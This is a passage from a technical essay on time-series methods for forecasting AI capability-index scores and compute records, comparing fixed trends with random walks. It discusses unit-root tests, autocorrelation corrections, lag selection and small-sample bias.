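m = n(1 − r)/(1 + r) = 14 × 0.41/1.59 ≈ 3.6

The standard error grows by a factor of √(n/m) = √(1.59/0.41), or about 2.0. That raises the standard error of the slope from 0.84 to about 1.6 points a year and widens the 95% interval to roughly 8.7 to 15.9. This interval is still too narrow. If the series contained only 3.6 independent observations, estimating a level and a slope would leave fewer than two degrees of freedom, and the interval would be several times wider.

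The formula is an approximation that assumes a long series. With n = 14, the full bracket gives 4.2 effective observations for an average instead of 3.6. The formula also applies to an average, while forecasters want a slope. Calculating the variance of the slope with r = 0.59, and correcting for autocorrelated residuals making the estimate of σ² too small, gives a multiplier of 1.9, so the shortcut's errors nearly cancel in this case.

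A more serious problem is that the estimate of r is too low. The trend line is fitted to the same data, so the residuals cross zero more often than the true deviations do. Detrending a random walk of 14 values typically leaves a residual autocorrelation of only around 0.4, even though each shock is permanent. A random walk could therefore easily have produced the 0.59 in the ECI data, so that value is not evidence that 41% of a gap closes each quarter.

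The formula also breaks down as r approaches 1. At r = 0.8 it gives 1.6 effective observations and a multiplier of 3. At r = 1 it gives zero observations and an infinite multiplier, but the true multiplier for a random walk of 14 quarterly values is 4.3. If each quarter's shock has standard deviation σ, the fitted slope has a standard deviation of 0.29σ across possible histories, while regression software would report a standard error of around 0.07σ.

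### The random-walk fit

Fitting the random walk with drift requires only the 13 quarterly changes. They average 2.73 points a quarter, or 10.9 a year, with a standard deviation of 2.18. Dividing that by √13 gives a standard error of 0.60 a quarter, or 2.4 a year. With 12 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for the drift runs from about 5.7 to 16.2 points a year.

The estimate of the drift depends on only two of the 14 values. When the steps are added up, every value in the middle enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels:

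average step = [(y₂ − y₁) + (y₃ − y₂) + … + (y₁₄ − y₁₃)] / 13 = (y₁₄ − y₁) / 13 = (161.3 − 125.8) / 13 = 2.73

The values in between affect the standard error but not the drift, so errors in the first and last values matter a lot. In the July table, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro an interval from 158.4 to 170.3. If GPT-4 stays at 125.8, moving the last value from the bottom of that interval to the top raises the drift from 10.0 to 13.7 points a year.

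The drift estimate also depends on the starting date. GPT-4 held the record at both the start and the end of 2023, so a series that begins in the fourth quarter of 2023 has the same first and last values but three fewer steps. Its drift is 35.5/10 = 3.55 points a quarter, or 14.2 points a year instead of 10.9. A forecaster who starts there assumes that 2023, when the record did not change, belongs to a different period.

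The interval from 5.7 to 16.2 is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the steps are independent, while consecutive steps in the example have a correlation of 0.54. The same correction as before multiplies the standard error by 1.8, to 4.4 points a year. Without the three zero steps of 2023, the correlation falls to 0.12, which suggests a change in the pace of progress more than a lasting tendency for large steps to follow large ones.

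### Why a high R-squared proves little

A spurious regression shows an apparent relationship between unrelated series. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 periods long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. About three-quarters of the regressions were significant by the usual 5% test. The reported standard errors were too small by a factor of about 5.6, so a t-statistic had to reach 11.2 instead of 2 to count as significant. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, the false-positive rate rose to 96% and the average R² to 0.59.

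A series does not need an exact unit root for this to happen. Granger and Newbold calculate that two unrelated AR(1) series of 20 observations, each with φ = 0.9, have an expected R² of 0.47.

Time is also a misleading predictor of a random walk. In Stock and Watson's simulations, regressing a driftless random walk of 150 observations on the date gave a median R² of 0.42, and the usual test at the 10% level found a trend 91% of the time. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports an R² of around 0.44 whatever the length of the series. After detrending, the residuals have only about 14% as much variation as the original series, so the line appears to explain much of the variation even though the date plays no part in generating the data.

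*Illustrating Spurious Regressions* (Giles, 2015) notes that a larger sample makes the problem of spurious regression worse, because the reported precision keeps improving even though there is still no real relationship.

These simulations mostly use random walks without drift, but the ECI record clearly has an upward drift. The earlier caution about METR's R² of 0.98 applies here too. If the ECI record were a random walk with the drift and step size estimated above, the drift would contribute about 1,700 to the total sum of squares over 14 quarters, and the shocks would contribute about 150. A fitted line would account for all of the drift's contribution and more than half of the shocks', leaving about 61 unexplained, so R² would be about 0.97. The actual R² of 0.95 is slightly lower than expected from a random walk.

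Granger and Newbold warn that a regression may be spurious if it has a high R² and a low Durbin-Watson statistic. Estima, an econometrics software publisher, gives the common rule of thumb that a regression is suspect if its R² is larger than its Durbin-Watson statistic. The ECI line fails this test by a wide margin, with an R² of 0.95 and a Durbin-Watson statistic of 0.49. Granger and Newbold conclude that an equation with strongly autocorrelated residuals is misspecified, however high its R². The ECI line could be misspecified because it leaves out a random walk, lags or a change in slope.

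Detrending a random walk also creates patterns that a forecaster may mistake for dynamics. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, show that the residuals appear to follow a cycle, with a spectral peak at a period of 0.83 times the sample length. The apparent cycle therefore gets longer as the sample grows. For 14 quarters, it would last 11.6 quarters, or almost three years. The ECI residuals do make one large swing, from positive to negative and back. A forecaster who fitted lags to them could predict a turning point that came only from fitting a straight line to a random walk.

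### Testing for a unit root

Econometricians have formal tests for choosing between the models. The Dickey-Fuller test starts from the hypothesis that the series has a unit root. With a constant and a trend, it uses the regression

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = c + dt + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ρ = φ − 1. Under a unit root, ρ is zero and the level of the series does not help to predict the next step. Under a fixed trend, ρ is negative, because a series above its line tends to grow more slowly. The test statistic is the estimate of ρ divided by its standard error.

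The usual critical values for a t-statistic are wrong here because the predictor is a random walk if the random-walk hypothesis is true. In Stock and Watson's simulations, an ordinary t-test at the 10% level rejected a true random walk 48% of the time. Their version of the test, with a constant but no trend, rejects at that level only when the statistic is below −2.57. Adding a trend moves the threshold further from zero, and with only 13 equations the 5% threshold is about −3.8.

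For the ECI data, the estimate of ρ is −0.38 with a standard error of 0.146, so the statistic is −2.6 and the test does not reject a unit root. Analysts often add earlier steps as predictors to remove autocorrelation from εₜ, which turns the test into the augmented Dickey-Fuller test. Adding one earlier step changes the statistic to −3.3, which is still not enough to reject a unit root at the 5% level but shows how sensitive the test is to a single extra coefficient.

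The KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the series is stationary around a trend. It fits a straight line and keeps a running total of the residuals, Sₜ = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ. When a series wanders away from its line for long periods, the running total becomes large. The statistic is

KPSS = ΣSₜ² / (n²λ²)

where λ² is an estimate of the residuals' long-run variance, which includes their autocorrelation. A value above 0.146 rejects a fixed trend at the 5% level, according to critical values that assume a very long series.

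For the ECI, ΣSₜ² is 365. If λ² ignores autocorrelation, it equals 8.5 and the statistic is 0.22, which firmly rejects a fixed trend. If λ² includes the correlation at lag 1 with the usual half weight, it rises to 13.5 and the statistic falls to 0.14, just below the threshold. The result therefore depends on how much autocorrelation the analyst includes. In simulations, the KPSS test rejects true fixed trends too often when samples are small and the residuals are strongly autocorrelated. Raising the critical values can correct this, but it makes the test much less able to detect a real random walk.

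| Dickey-Fuller result | KPSS result | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a unit root | Does not reject a fixed trend | Fixed trend |
| Does not reject a unit root | Rejects a fixed trend | Random walk |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | Too little information |
| Rejects | Rejects | Neither simple model fits |

With autocorrelation included, the ECI falls in the third row. Failing to reject a unit root is weak evidence for one, because the test has low power, which means it often misses a fixed trend that exists. By a rough calculation, if φ were truly 0.59, the large-sample standard error of its estimate from 13 equations would be √((1 − 0.59²)/13), or 0.22. The distance from 0.59 to 1 is then less than two standard errors, but rejecting a unit root requires a distance of nearly four. Small-sample bias lowers the estimate of φ, which brings the distance somewhat closer to the required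 one, but the test would still usually miss the fixed trend.

Simulation studies seldom consider series this short. In *Selection of Unit Root Test on the Basis of Length*, Arltová and Fedorová compare unit-root tests on series of 25 to 500 observations, and the ECI example has little more than half as many values as their shortest series. Longer series may not settle the question either. Stock and Watson describe work by Nelson and Plosser, who applied Dickey-Fuller tests to 14 annual economic series covering 60 to 100 years. They could not reject a unit root in output, wages, prices, money or asset prices, and only unemployment appeared not to have one. According to Stock and Watson, a finite series can never establish with certainty that a process has a unit root and can at most show that a random walk is a good approximation.

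Gonzalo and Lee (1996) found in simulations that the Dickey-Fuller test's low power and its errors in size (the rate at which it rejects a true hypothesis) are similar to those of ordinary t-tests on the coefficients of stationary autoregressions, and often less severe. An analyst who avoids unit-root tests because they are unreliable has as much reason to distrust a t-test on φ in an AR(1). A break in the trend adds another difficulty, since a fixed trend whose slope changes once can look like a unit root.

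### Correcting the standard error

Since the tests cannot distinguish a fixed trend from a random walk, a forecaster might keep the straight line and correct its standard error for autocorrelation. The common correction methods give quite different standard errors for the example.

| Method | Growth, points a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no correction | 12.3 | 0.8 |
| Newey-West, two lags | 12.3 | 1.1 |
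| Prais-Winsten, one pass with ρ = 0.59 | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| Least squares with the effective sample size | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Average of the steps (differencing) | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| Least squares, if the series is a random walk | 12.3 | 2.6 |

Newey-West keeps the least-squares slope and recalculates its standard error. It multiplies each residual by its quarter's distance from the middle of the sample. It then adds up the squares of these products and the cross-products of nearby quarters, with less weight on pairs that are further apart. In a long series this works for many kinds of autocorrelation, so the analyst does not have to assume an AR(1).

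In a short series, Newey-West understates the uncertainty in the slope because it uses residuals from a line chosen to fit the same data closely. Adding lags does not help. The standard error for the ECI slope is 1.02, 1.06 and 1.04 points a year with one, two and three lags. If every lag had full weight, the standard error would be zero, because least squares makes the residuals, weighted by time, sum to zero.

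Prais-Winsten changes the regression itself. The analyst estimates the autocorrelation of the errors, here called ρ, from the residuals. The analyst then subtracts ρ times the previous quarter's value from each observation, does the same to the constant and the time variable, and fits the line again. If the errors follow an AR(1) with that ρ, the transformed errors are independent. The first quarter has no previous value to subtract, so the method multiplies it by √(1 − ρ²) instead. The older Cochrane-Orcutt procedure drops the first quarter, which is a substantial loss when there are only 14 observations.

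Both procedures need a good estimate of ρ, but detrending makes the estimate too low when the true value is near 1. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that the Cochrane-Orcutt correction only partly removes the bias towards finding a trend. In the ECI example, Prais-Winsten gives a standard error of 1.1, but the straight line's standard error would be 2.6 if the series were a random walk.

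Differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one, amounts to setting ρ to 1. Granger and Newbold recommend it for highly autocorrelated series, though not as a universal solution. In their simulations of unrelated random walks with one predictor, differencing cut the share of false positives at the 5% level from 76% to 8%. They also cite a regression of British consumption on two other economic series for 1947 to 1962, a period about as short as the ECI series. Differencing lowered the corrected R² from 0.99 to −0.03 and raised the Durbin-Watson statistic from 0.59 to 2.21, so the apparent relationship disappeared.

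Differencing also has drawbacks. If the ECI followed a fixed line with independent errors of the size found above, the average step would have a true standard error of 1.4 points a year, against 0.84 for the fitted line, because it uses only the first and last values and ignores the 12 in between. Differencing would also create a correlation of −0.5 between neighbouring steps. If the errors are autocorrelated, differencing may not remove all of the autocorrelation, and the ECI steps still have an autocorrelation of 0.54. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, tests on differenced series whose steps were still correlated rejected true hypotheses about twice as often as they should have.

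Granger and Newbold suggest building models in both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. For the ECI, that means reporting growth of 11 to 12 points a year with a standard error of at least 2.4. Reporting the uncorrected standard error of 0.84 assumes a fixed line with independent errors, which is inconsistent with the residuals.

### The case for each model

Because the data cannot distinguish a fixed trend from a random walk, the choice has to rest partly on how developers produce compute and capability. The argument for a fixed trend is strongest for training compute. A very large run needs chips, buildings and electricity, which developers and their suppliers arrange years ahead. If a developer uses an unusual amount of hardware to train a model well above the trend, it has used capacity early, and its next run cannot be much larger until new sites open. A developer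 that falls behind may still have hardware on order and catch up when it arrives. Budgets also pull compute back toward the trend if a company plans its spending over several years and an expensive run leaves less for the next one.

The compute record contains one extraordinary jump. Grok 3 used about nine times as much compute as the previous record holder, Llama 3.1-405B, released seven months earlier. Over the following five months, the record grew about 2.5-fold a year, slower than its average of 3.9-fold. This slowdown would be expected if compute were returning to a fixed trend. But in a random walk, an ordinary step would also usually follow an extraordinary one, and without data after July 2025, we can't tell whether the record returned to the old trend line.

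The argument has a weakness even in theory. Physical limits and budgets can hold compute near a planned path, but the path can change permanently. If a large run leads to a successful product, investors may pay for more data centres, and the higher spending can last. Compute might then return to its path over a few quarters while the path moves like a random walk over several years. A test on a short series is unlikely to distinguish these two movements.

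Permanent shocks are easier to justify for capability. Once researchers find a better training method, other developers can learn it and later models can build on it. There is no obvious reason for progress to then slow until capability returns to its earlier trend. A high score that comes from luck or heavy optimisation for particular tests may be only a temporary shock, because later models may not inherit the advantage.

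Reasoning models are the clearest case of a lasting advance. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the previous record in September 2024. In Epoch AI's later edition of the index, the best model without reasoning by February 2025, GPT-4.5, scored only 137.6, while o1 had already scored 142.7. If records had risen from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 at the slower pace of non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, they would have reached about 142 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, so the gap from the old path had grown to about 20 points instead of closing.

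The quarterly steps also fit lasting shocks better than temporary ones. In the third and fourth quarters of 2024, the record rose by 12.7 points, which is 7.2 more than two average steps. In the next three quarters it rose by 7.3 points, only 0.9 less than three average steps. If deviations faded by 41% a quarter, growth in those three quarters should have been well below average. This is one episode, and the average includes the quiet year of 2023, so the episode cannot prove that shocks are permanent.

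The reasoning models also show a limit of the random walk with drift. Its average growth rate is constant, so it can represent a lasting acceleration only as a run of positive shocks. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace of improvement rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. METR's time horizons show a similar pattern, with a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

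One alternative is to let the growth rate follow a random walk. Stock and Watson consider this for American output and reject it on the evidence available to them. The ECI's 13 steps are far too few to estimate how much its growth rate changes from step to step, and forecasts from this model would spread out even faster than those in the table above.

For the ECI, the random walk with drift is the safer starting point because it allows for advances that do not fade. Its three-year spread is 7.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the fixed trend. Forecasters should use the fixed trend only if they have a reason to expect capability to return to a trend line. For compute, they could defend either model and should show both, because the physical argument for a fixed path is plausible but the public data end too early to test it.

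## Choosing the number of lags

The random walk with drift bases its forecast on the latest value and the average step. Earlier values could help too, for example if fast quarters tend to follow fast quarters. The 14 ECI records give some support for one extra lag, but that support depends on two episodes, the quiet year of 2023 and the jump in late 2024. The records give no support for a third lag.

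### One lag and two lags on the same quarters

An AR(2) has no equations for the first two quarters, which leaves 12 target quarters, starting with the third quarter of 2023. An AR(1) could use 13, but a fair comparison needs the same targets for both. Least squares on Epoch AI's July scores gives

AR(1): yₜ = −4.07 + 1.05yₜ₋₁

AR(2): yₜ = 2.19 + 1.56yₜ₋₁ − 0.56yₜ₋₂

The AR(1) coefficient has a standard error of 0.05. The two AR(2) coefficients have standard errors of 0.27 and 0.30.

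A coefficient of 1.05 makes the AR(1) explosive, so each step tends to be larger than the one before. The fitted step is 2.3 points when the record is 125.8 and 4.1 points when it is 161.3. The equation gives a record of 226 points in the second quarter of 2029, compared with 194 from the random walk with drift. But 1.05 is only about one standard error above 1, so there is hardly any evidence for explosive growth. The estimate is above 1 because the record did not rise in 2023, when it was low, and rose afterwards. An equation with only a constant and one lag needs a coefficient above 1 to represent faster growth at higher levels.

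The behaviour of an AR(2) depends on the roots of

z² − φ₁z − φ₂ = 0

which for the ECI is z² − 1.56z + 0.56 = 0. The roots are about 0.99 and 0.57. A shock to an AR(2) has two components, and each root is the fraction of one component that remains after a quarter. One component is almost permanent, while the other loses 43% of its size each quarter. Because both roots are below 1, the fitted series would eventually settle at a fixed level, 2.19/(1 − 1.557 + 0.562), or more than 400 points. That number has no practical meaning. It only shows that the fitted AR(2) is extremely close to having a unit root.

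### Why two lags are hard to separate

Over the 12 target quarters, the records one and two quarters back have a correlation of 0.985, so the regression can hardly separate their effects.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures the damage. Suppose a regression contains only lag 1. If σ² is the variance of the shocks and S is the sum of squared deviations of lag 1 from its mean, the variance of its coefficient is σ²/S. Now add lag 2. Least squares estimates φ₁ only from the part of lag 1 that lag 2 cannot predict. If r is the correlation between the lags, lag 2 accounts for a share r² of S and leaves S(1 − r²). The variance becomes

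Var(φ̂₁) = σ² / [S(1 − r²)]

Dividing this by σ²/S gives

VIF = 1 / (1 − r²)

Swapping the lags in this argument gives the same factor for φ₂. In the ECI example, S is 1,610, but adding lag 2 to the regression leaves only 49 of it, so the VIF is about 33. This alone would multiply the standard errors by the square root of the VIF, or 5.8. The standard error on lag 1 actually rises slightly less, from 0.05 to 0.27, because the AR(2) also has smaller residuals.

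Replacing lag 2 with a time trend doesn't avoid collinearity. The date and the previous quarter's record have a correlation of 0.97, which gives a variance inflation factor of about 15.

Multicollinearity mainly harms the separate coefficients. Their sizes and even their signs can change when the analyst removes one or two quarters.

| Target quarters | φ₁ | φ₂ | Forecast for Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
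| All 12 | 1.56 | −0.56 | 164.5 |
| Without Q4 2024 | 1.38 | −0.37 | 164.7 |
| Without Q3 and Q4 2024 | 1.02 | 0.07 | 165.5 |

Dropping the last two quarters of 2024 lowers the estimate of φ₁ by a third and changes the sign of φ₂, but it moves the one-step forecast by only one point, about half a typical shock. Errors in the two coefficients largely cancel because when the estimate of φ₁ is too high, the estimate of φ₂ is too low, and the forecast multiplies them by nearly equal numbers.

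Someone who only wants forecasts can therefore tolerate unreliable coefficients. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Time Series Regression and Forecasting* similarly treats interpreting coefficients as secondary in forecasting and avoiding overfitting as crucial.

However, the forecast is reliable only while the lags keep their usual relation. If the next model raised the record by 10 points in one quarter, far more than any step in the data, the AR(2) fitted to all 12 targets would predict a further step of 6.9 points, while the version fitted without late 2024 would predict 4.7. The two versions would disagree most after a surprise, when people are also most likely to ask for a new forecast.

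### Rewriting the model in levels and changes

A small rearrangement makes the AR(2) much easier to read. Adding and subtracting φ₂yₜ₋₁ on the right-hand side gives

yₜ = c + (φ₁ + φ₂)yₜ₋₁ − φ₂(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂)

The model now has a level term and a term for last quarter's change. With the ECI estimates it is

yₜ = 2.19 + 0.995yₜ₋₁ + 0.56(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂)

The coefficient on the level is almost 1, so the equation is nearly a random walk. The coefficient on the last change, or momentum, is 0.56, which means that 56% of one quarter's change carries over to the next.

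The forecasts and residuals are identical, but the level and the last change have a correlation of only 0.53, and the VIF is 1.4 instead of 33. The standard error on the level is 0.055, much smaller than those on the two lags. The standard error on momentum is still 0.30 because this coefficient is −φ₂. Rearranging the equation cannot add information about momentum, which is uncertain because the data contain only 12 changes, several of them similar.

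Since the level coefficient is so close to 1, a forecaster can fix it there and save a coefficient. That leaves a random walk with momentum:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = 1.49 + 0.55(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂)

Here the standard error on momentum is 0.24.

Momentum of 0.55 would more than double the long-run effect of a surprise on the forecast. In a plain random walk, a 4-point surprise stays at 4 points. With momentum, the next quarter adds 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 points, the one after adds 1.2, and the total approaches 4/(1 − 0.55), or almost 9 points. The lag would also make the forecast range much wider, even if a forecaster added it to get a more precise forecast. After three years, one standard deviation of future shocks would be 12.5 points, compared with 7.5 for the random walk with drift.

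### Does the momentum survive without late 2024?

The two largest steps in the example, 6.6 and 6.1 points in the third and fourth quarters of 2024, both came from early reasoning models, so they arguably belong to a single advance. The refits below leave out those two quarters, the 2023 quarters with zero steps, or both groups. The remaining quarters are unchanged, so the model still predicts the first quarter of 2025 from the 6.1-point step.

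| Target quarters | Momentum in the AR(2) | Momentum with the level coefficient fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.56 (0.30) | 0.55 (0.24) |
| Without Q3 and Q4 2024 | −0.07 (0.28) | 0.36 (0.23) |
| From Q1 2024 on | 0.37 (0.31) | 0.30 (0.28) |
| From Q1 2024 on, without Q3 and Q4 2024 | −0.20 (0.25) | 0.05 (0.23) |

Standard errors are in parentheses. Removing the two large steps eliminates the momentum in the AR(2) but leaves about two-thirds of it when the level coefficient is fixed at 1. This remaining momentum comes from 2023. Steps were repeatedly zero while GPT-4 held the record and repeatedly positive later, a pattern that a regression cannot distinguish from momentum. The AR(2) can instead account for this contrast by raising its level coefficient to 1.09, an explosive value. Removing both the two large steps and 2023 leaves momentum close to zero in one model and slightly negative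 in the other.

Leaving out the largest steps removes the observations most favourable to momentum, so the estimate would probably have fallen even if momentum were real. Still, the refits show that the estimate depends on two quarters and a quiet year. A forecaster who extends it to 2029 is assuming that these episodes reflect a permanent property of the series.

The AR(2) again gives momentum of 0.56, with the same standard error, when fitted to the revised scores in Epoch AI's later edition of the index. But that edition contains the same two jumps and the same flat year, so the result does not count as a second piece of evidence.

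Independent measurement error in the scores would hide momentum rather than create it, but it can make extra lags appear useful for other reasons. A random walk observed with error follows no autoregression of finite order, and longer autoregressions approximate it better. In a University of Warwick simulation exercise with a similar process, which would also need infinitely many lags, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common rule for choosing lags, selects more lags as the sample grows.

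Lags can also stand in for a feature that the analyst has left out of the model. In the statsmodels example on American housing starts, automatic selection chooses all 13 available lags. When the analyst adds a separate average for each calendar month, automatic selection chooses only one, because the other lags had been reproducing the seasonal pattern. The ECI has no obvious seasonal pattern, but a change in the pace of progress could also cause automatic selection to choose extra lags by making neighbouring steps alike.

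Adding a third lag barely improves the fit. It requires dropping another target quarter, which leaves 11. On those 11 quarters, the third lag reduces the sum of squared residuals by 3%, and its coefficient is 0.18 with a standard error of 0.38.

### AIC, BIC and the small-sample correction

Adding a lag always reduces the sum of squared residuals, or at worst leaves it unchanged. Information criteria therefore add a penalty for each estimated quantity, and the analyst chooses the model with the lowest total. For n target quarters, residual sum of squares RSS and k estimated quantities, the three usual criteria are, apart from a constant that is the same for every model,

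AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC is the Bayesian information criterion, and AICc is AIC with a correction for small samples. The count k includes the constant, the lag coefficients and the error variance σ².

| Model, 12 target quarters | k | RSS | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 2 | 48.9 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
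| AR(1) | 3 | 44.8 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 24.8 |
| AR(2) | 4 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 21.7 | 25.5 |

Of the three models, the AR(2) has the lowest AIC and BIC, though its BIC is lowest by only 0.1. The random walk has the lowest AICc, and the AR(2) has the highest.

The criteria disagree only because their penalties differ in size. With 12 targets, moving from one lag to two must cut RSS by more than 15% to lower AIC, 19% to lower BIC, and 32% to lower AICc. The second lag cuts RSS by 29%, which lowers AIC and BIC but not AICc. Adding another coefficient to the two-lag model would lower AICc only if it cut the remaining RSS by more than 41%.

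AICc deserves more weight here because the AR(2) estimates four quantities from 12 targets. Hurvich and Tsai derived AICc for regressions and autoregressions, and recommended it for small samples and for models in which the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations. In *A Corrected Akaike Information Criterion for Vector Autoregressive Model Selection* (1993), they extended the correction to models of several series and found that it chose the number of lags better than AIC in small samples. According to the Warwick exercise, AIC tends to choose too many lags and AICc works better when n is small. Broersen, who studies the choice of autoregressive order in finite samples, describes a constant penalty of 3 per coefficient as a compromise between too many lags and too few. Applied to the ECI, that penalty gives 22.9 for the random walk and 23.8 for the AR(2),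 so the random walk again has the lower score.

Results for other short series are similar. *Forecasting very short time series*, a textbook section, recommends AICc when there are too few observations to hold some back for testing, because AICc approximates the squared error of one-step forecasts on new data. The section includes results from an automatic ARIMA procedure on the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations from the M-competition, a forecasting contest. The procedure chose a model with no parameters (white noise or a random walk) for 54 series, one parameter for 73, and more than one for the remaining 17, or 12%.

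Two details of the calculation can change the number of lags chosen. All models must be fitted to the same target quarters, but software often fits each model to as many as it can use. Using 13 targets raises the AR(1)'s AIC from 21.8 to 23.3, even though the model is no worse. Software also differs in whether k includes the error variance. Including it doesn't affect comparisons by AIC or BIC, because it adds the same penalty to every model, but it does affect AICc, whose correction grows faster than k. Leaving the variance out would reduce the random walk's AICc lead over the AR(2) from 3.3 points to 1.5.

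The list of candidates matters even more. Two further models have a lower AICc than the random walk with drift.

| Model, 12 target quarters | k | RSS | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with momentum | 3 | 32.0 | 17.8 | 19.2 | 20.8 |
| AR(1) with a time trend | 4 | 21.1 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 20.5 |

The random walk with momentum fits as well as the AR(2) with one coefficient fewer, and its AICc is 1.4 points below that of the random walk with drift. So the AICc results count against estimating two free lags, but not against including momentum. The 1.4-point advantage is sensitive to which quarters are used as targets. Without the third and fourth quarters of 2024, the random walk with drift has the lower AICc by 1.5 points. If the targets start in 2024, which removes only two zero steps, it is lower by 2.9 points. The advantage is also somewhat overstated, because the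 AR(2) estimates on the same data were part of the reason for fixing the level coefficient at 1.

The AR(1) with a time trend has the lowest AICc, but AICc does not compare it fairly with a random walk. The penalty is based on an assumed average improvement in fit from a useless coefficient. When the data follow a random walk, a trend line and a level term improve the fit by much more than that, for the same reason that ordinary t-tests so often find trends in random walks. The Dickey-Fuller test allows for this, and it did not reject a unit root. Information criteria are better suited to choosing the number of lags after the analyst has decided between a fixed trend and a random walk.

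### Why short series understate persistence

The AR(1) with a time trend has an estimated lag coefficient of 0.476, which would mean that more than half of any gap from the trend closes within one quarter. But least squares underestimates persistence in short series, and the bias is severe when the model includes a trend.

The cause is the same as for the straight line's residuals, whose autocorrelation was too low because the line was fitted to the same data. A long run of high values pulls up the estimated average or trend line, so later values look like a return to normal.

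van Giersbergen (2004), in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias in Stable AR*, gives approximations for the average error in an AR(1) whose true coefficient is ρ. With n equations they are

- −2ρ/n with neither a constant nor a trend
- −(1 + 3ρ)/n with a constant
- −(2 + 4ρ)/n with a constant and a trend

For ρ = 0.9 and n = 14, the bias with a constant is −(1 + 2.7)/14 = −0.26, so the average estimate would be about 0.64. With a trend, the bias is −(2 + 3.6)/14 = −0.40, and the average estimate falls to 0.50. A gap takes six and a half quarters to halve when ρ is 0.9 but only one quarter when ρ is 0.50, so an analyst with 14 observations could easily conclude that shocks fade within months when they last for years. With 100 observations, the bias with a trend would be only −0.06.

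The formula with a constant alone assumes that the series has no growth, so it does not apply to the AR(1) without a trend that gave 1.05. The version with a trend does apply to the estimate of 0.476. Solving

ρ − (2 + 4ρ)/12 = 0.476

gives ρ = 0.96. At that value, half of a gap would survive for more than four years. Using all 13 possible targets, as in the Dickey-Fuller regression, raises the uncorrected estimate to 0.62 and the corrected one to 1.12. The corrected values are on either side of 1, so the apparent return to trend may be entirely the result of bias.

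These corrections are rough. Van Giersbergen simulated series of 25, 50 and 100 observations, mainly to test how the bias with a trend compares with the bias without one. That comparison held up well even for ρ close to 1. But van Giersbergen warns that the formulas for the bias itself can be far off as ρ approaches 1, the region that matters most for the ECI.

Two-lag models have the same problem. According to van Giersbergen's results, including a constant and a trend in an AR(2) lowers each lag coefficient by about 2(1 + φ₂)/n, on top of the bias that exists without them. With φ₂ = −0.56 and n = 12, each coefficient falls by about 0.07, and their sum, the level coefficient, falls by about 0.15. Momentum is −φ₂, so it looks about 0.07 larger than it is. In a short series with a trend, some of the apparent momentum may therefore come from the estimation method.

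There are two common ways to correct the bias by simulation. One is a median-unbiased estimator, which finds the true coefficient that would typically produce the analyst's estimate. The analyst takes a grid of candidate values up to 1, simulates thousands of series of the same length as the data for each candidate, and fits the same model to each series. The corrected estimate is the candidate whose median estimate equals the actual one. If the actual estimate is higher than the median even for a candidate of 1, the corrected estimate is 1. The median is a better guide than the mean because estimates have a long tail of low values when the true coefficient is close to 1.

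To apply a bootstrap correction, the analyst generates many artificial series from the fitted model, drawing the shocks at random from its residuals, and refits the model to each series. If the refitted coefficients are on average 0.3 below the value used to generate the series, the analyst adds 0.3 to the original estimate. A single round corrects too little because it generates the series from a coefficient that is already too low, where the bias is smaller. By van Giersbergen's formula, the bias at the ECI estimate of 0.476 is 0.325, so one round would raise the estimate to only 0.80. Repeating the procedure from the corrected value brings it closer to 0.96.

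Neither method gives a precise answer with 12 residuals. Correcting the ECI estimate with the formula raises its standard error from 0.18 to 0.28. Both methods also assume that one model with constant coefficients generated the whole series, so they cannot correct an estimate distorted by a change in the pace of progress.

The bias can also affect other coefficients. If a predictor follows an AR(1) and its shocks are correlated with shocks to the series being forecast, least squares gives a biased coefficient on the predictor in small samples. Amihud and Hurvich (2002) propose a correction for this in *Predictive Regressions*.

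### When to add a lag

A sensible rule is to start from a random walk with drift and add a lag only if it lowers AICc when both models are fitted to the same target quarters, and still does so when any single episode is left out. The analyst should add the lag as a lagged change, with the level coefficient fixed at 1, unless there is good reason to believe in a fixed trend. This avoids most of the multicollinearity and the need to estimate the level coefficient, whose estimates are biased downward in short series.

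For the ECI, the lagged change passes the AICc comparison when all 12 targets are included, but fails when either 2023 or late 2024 is left out. The random walk with drift therefore remains the better base forecast. The version with momentum of 0.55 is useful as a second scenario to show how much further the record could move after a surprise. A forecaster who finds some momentum plausible on other grounds could use a prior that shrinks the coefficient towards zero instead of choosing between 0 and 0.55.

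Waiting for more data will not resolve the question soon. The large-sample standard error of a momentum coefficient m is roughly √((1 − m²)/n), where n is the number of target quarters. If true momentum were 0.3, the estimate would be two standard errors from zero only after about 40 target quarters, so the ECI series would have to continue until 2033 without a break.

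## Testing for structural breaks

A random walk with drift has a constant average growth rate. In the ECI example, the average step was 0.3 points a quarter up to the first quarter of 2024 and 3.8 points afterwards. If that change was a structural break, a single growth rate fits neither period. But splitting 14 values leaves very few before and after the break, and a search for breaks in a short, autocorrelated series will often find a false one.

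### A bend, a jump or a curve

A trend can change in several ways, and each has different consequences for a forecast. If the change happens at time τ, a line that allows for both a jump and a bend is

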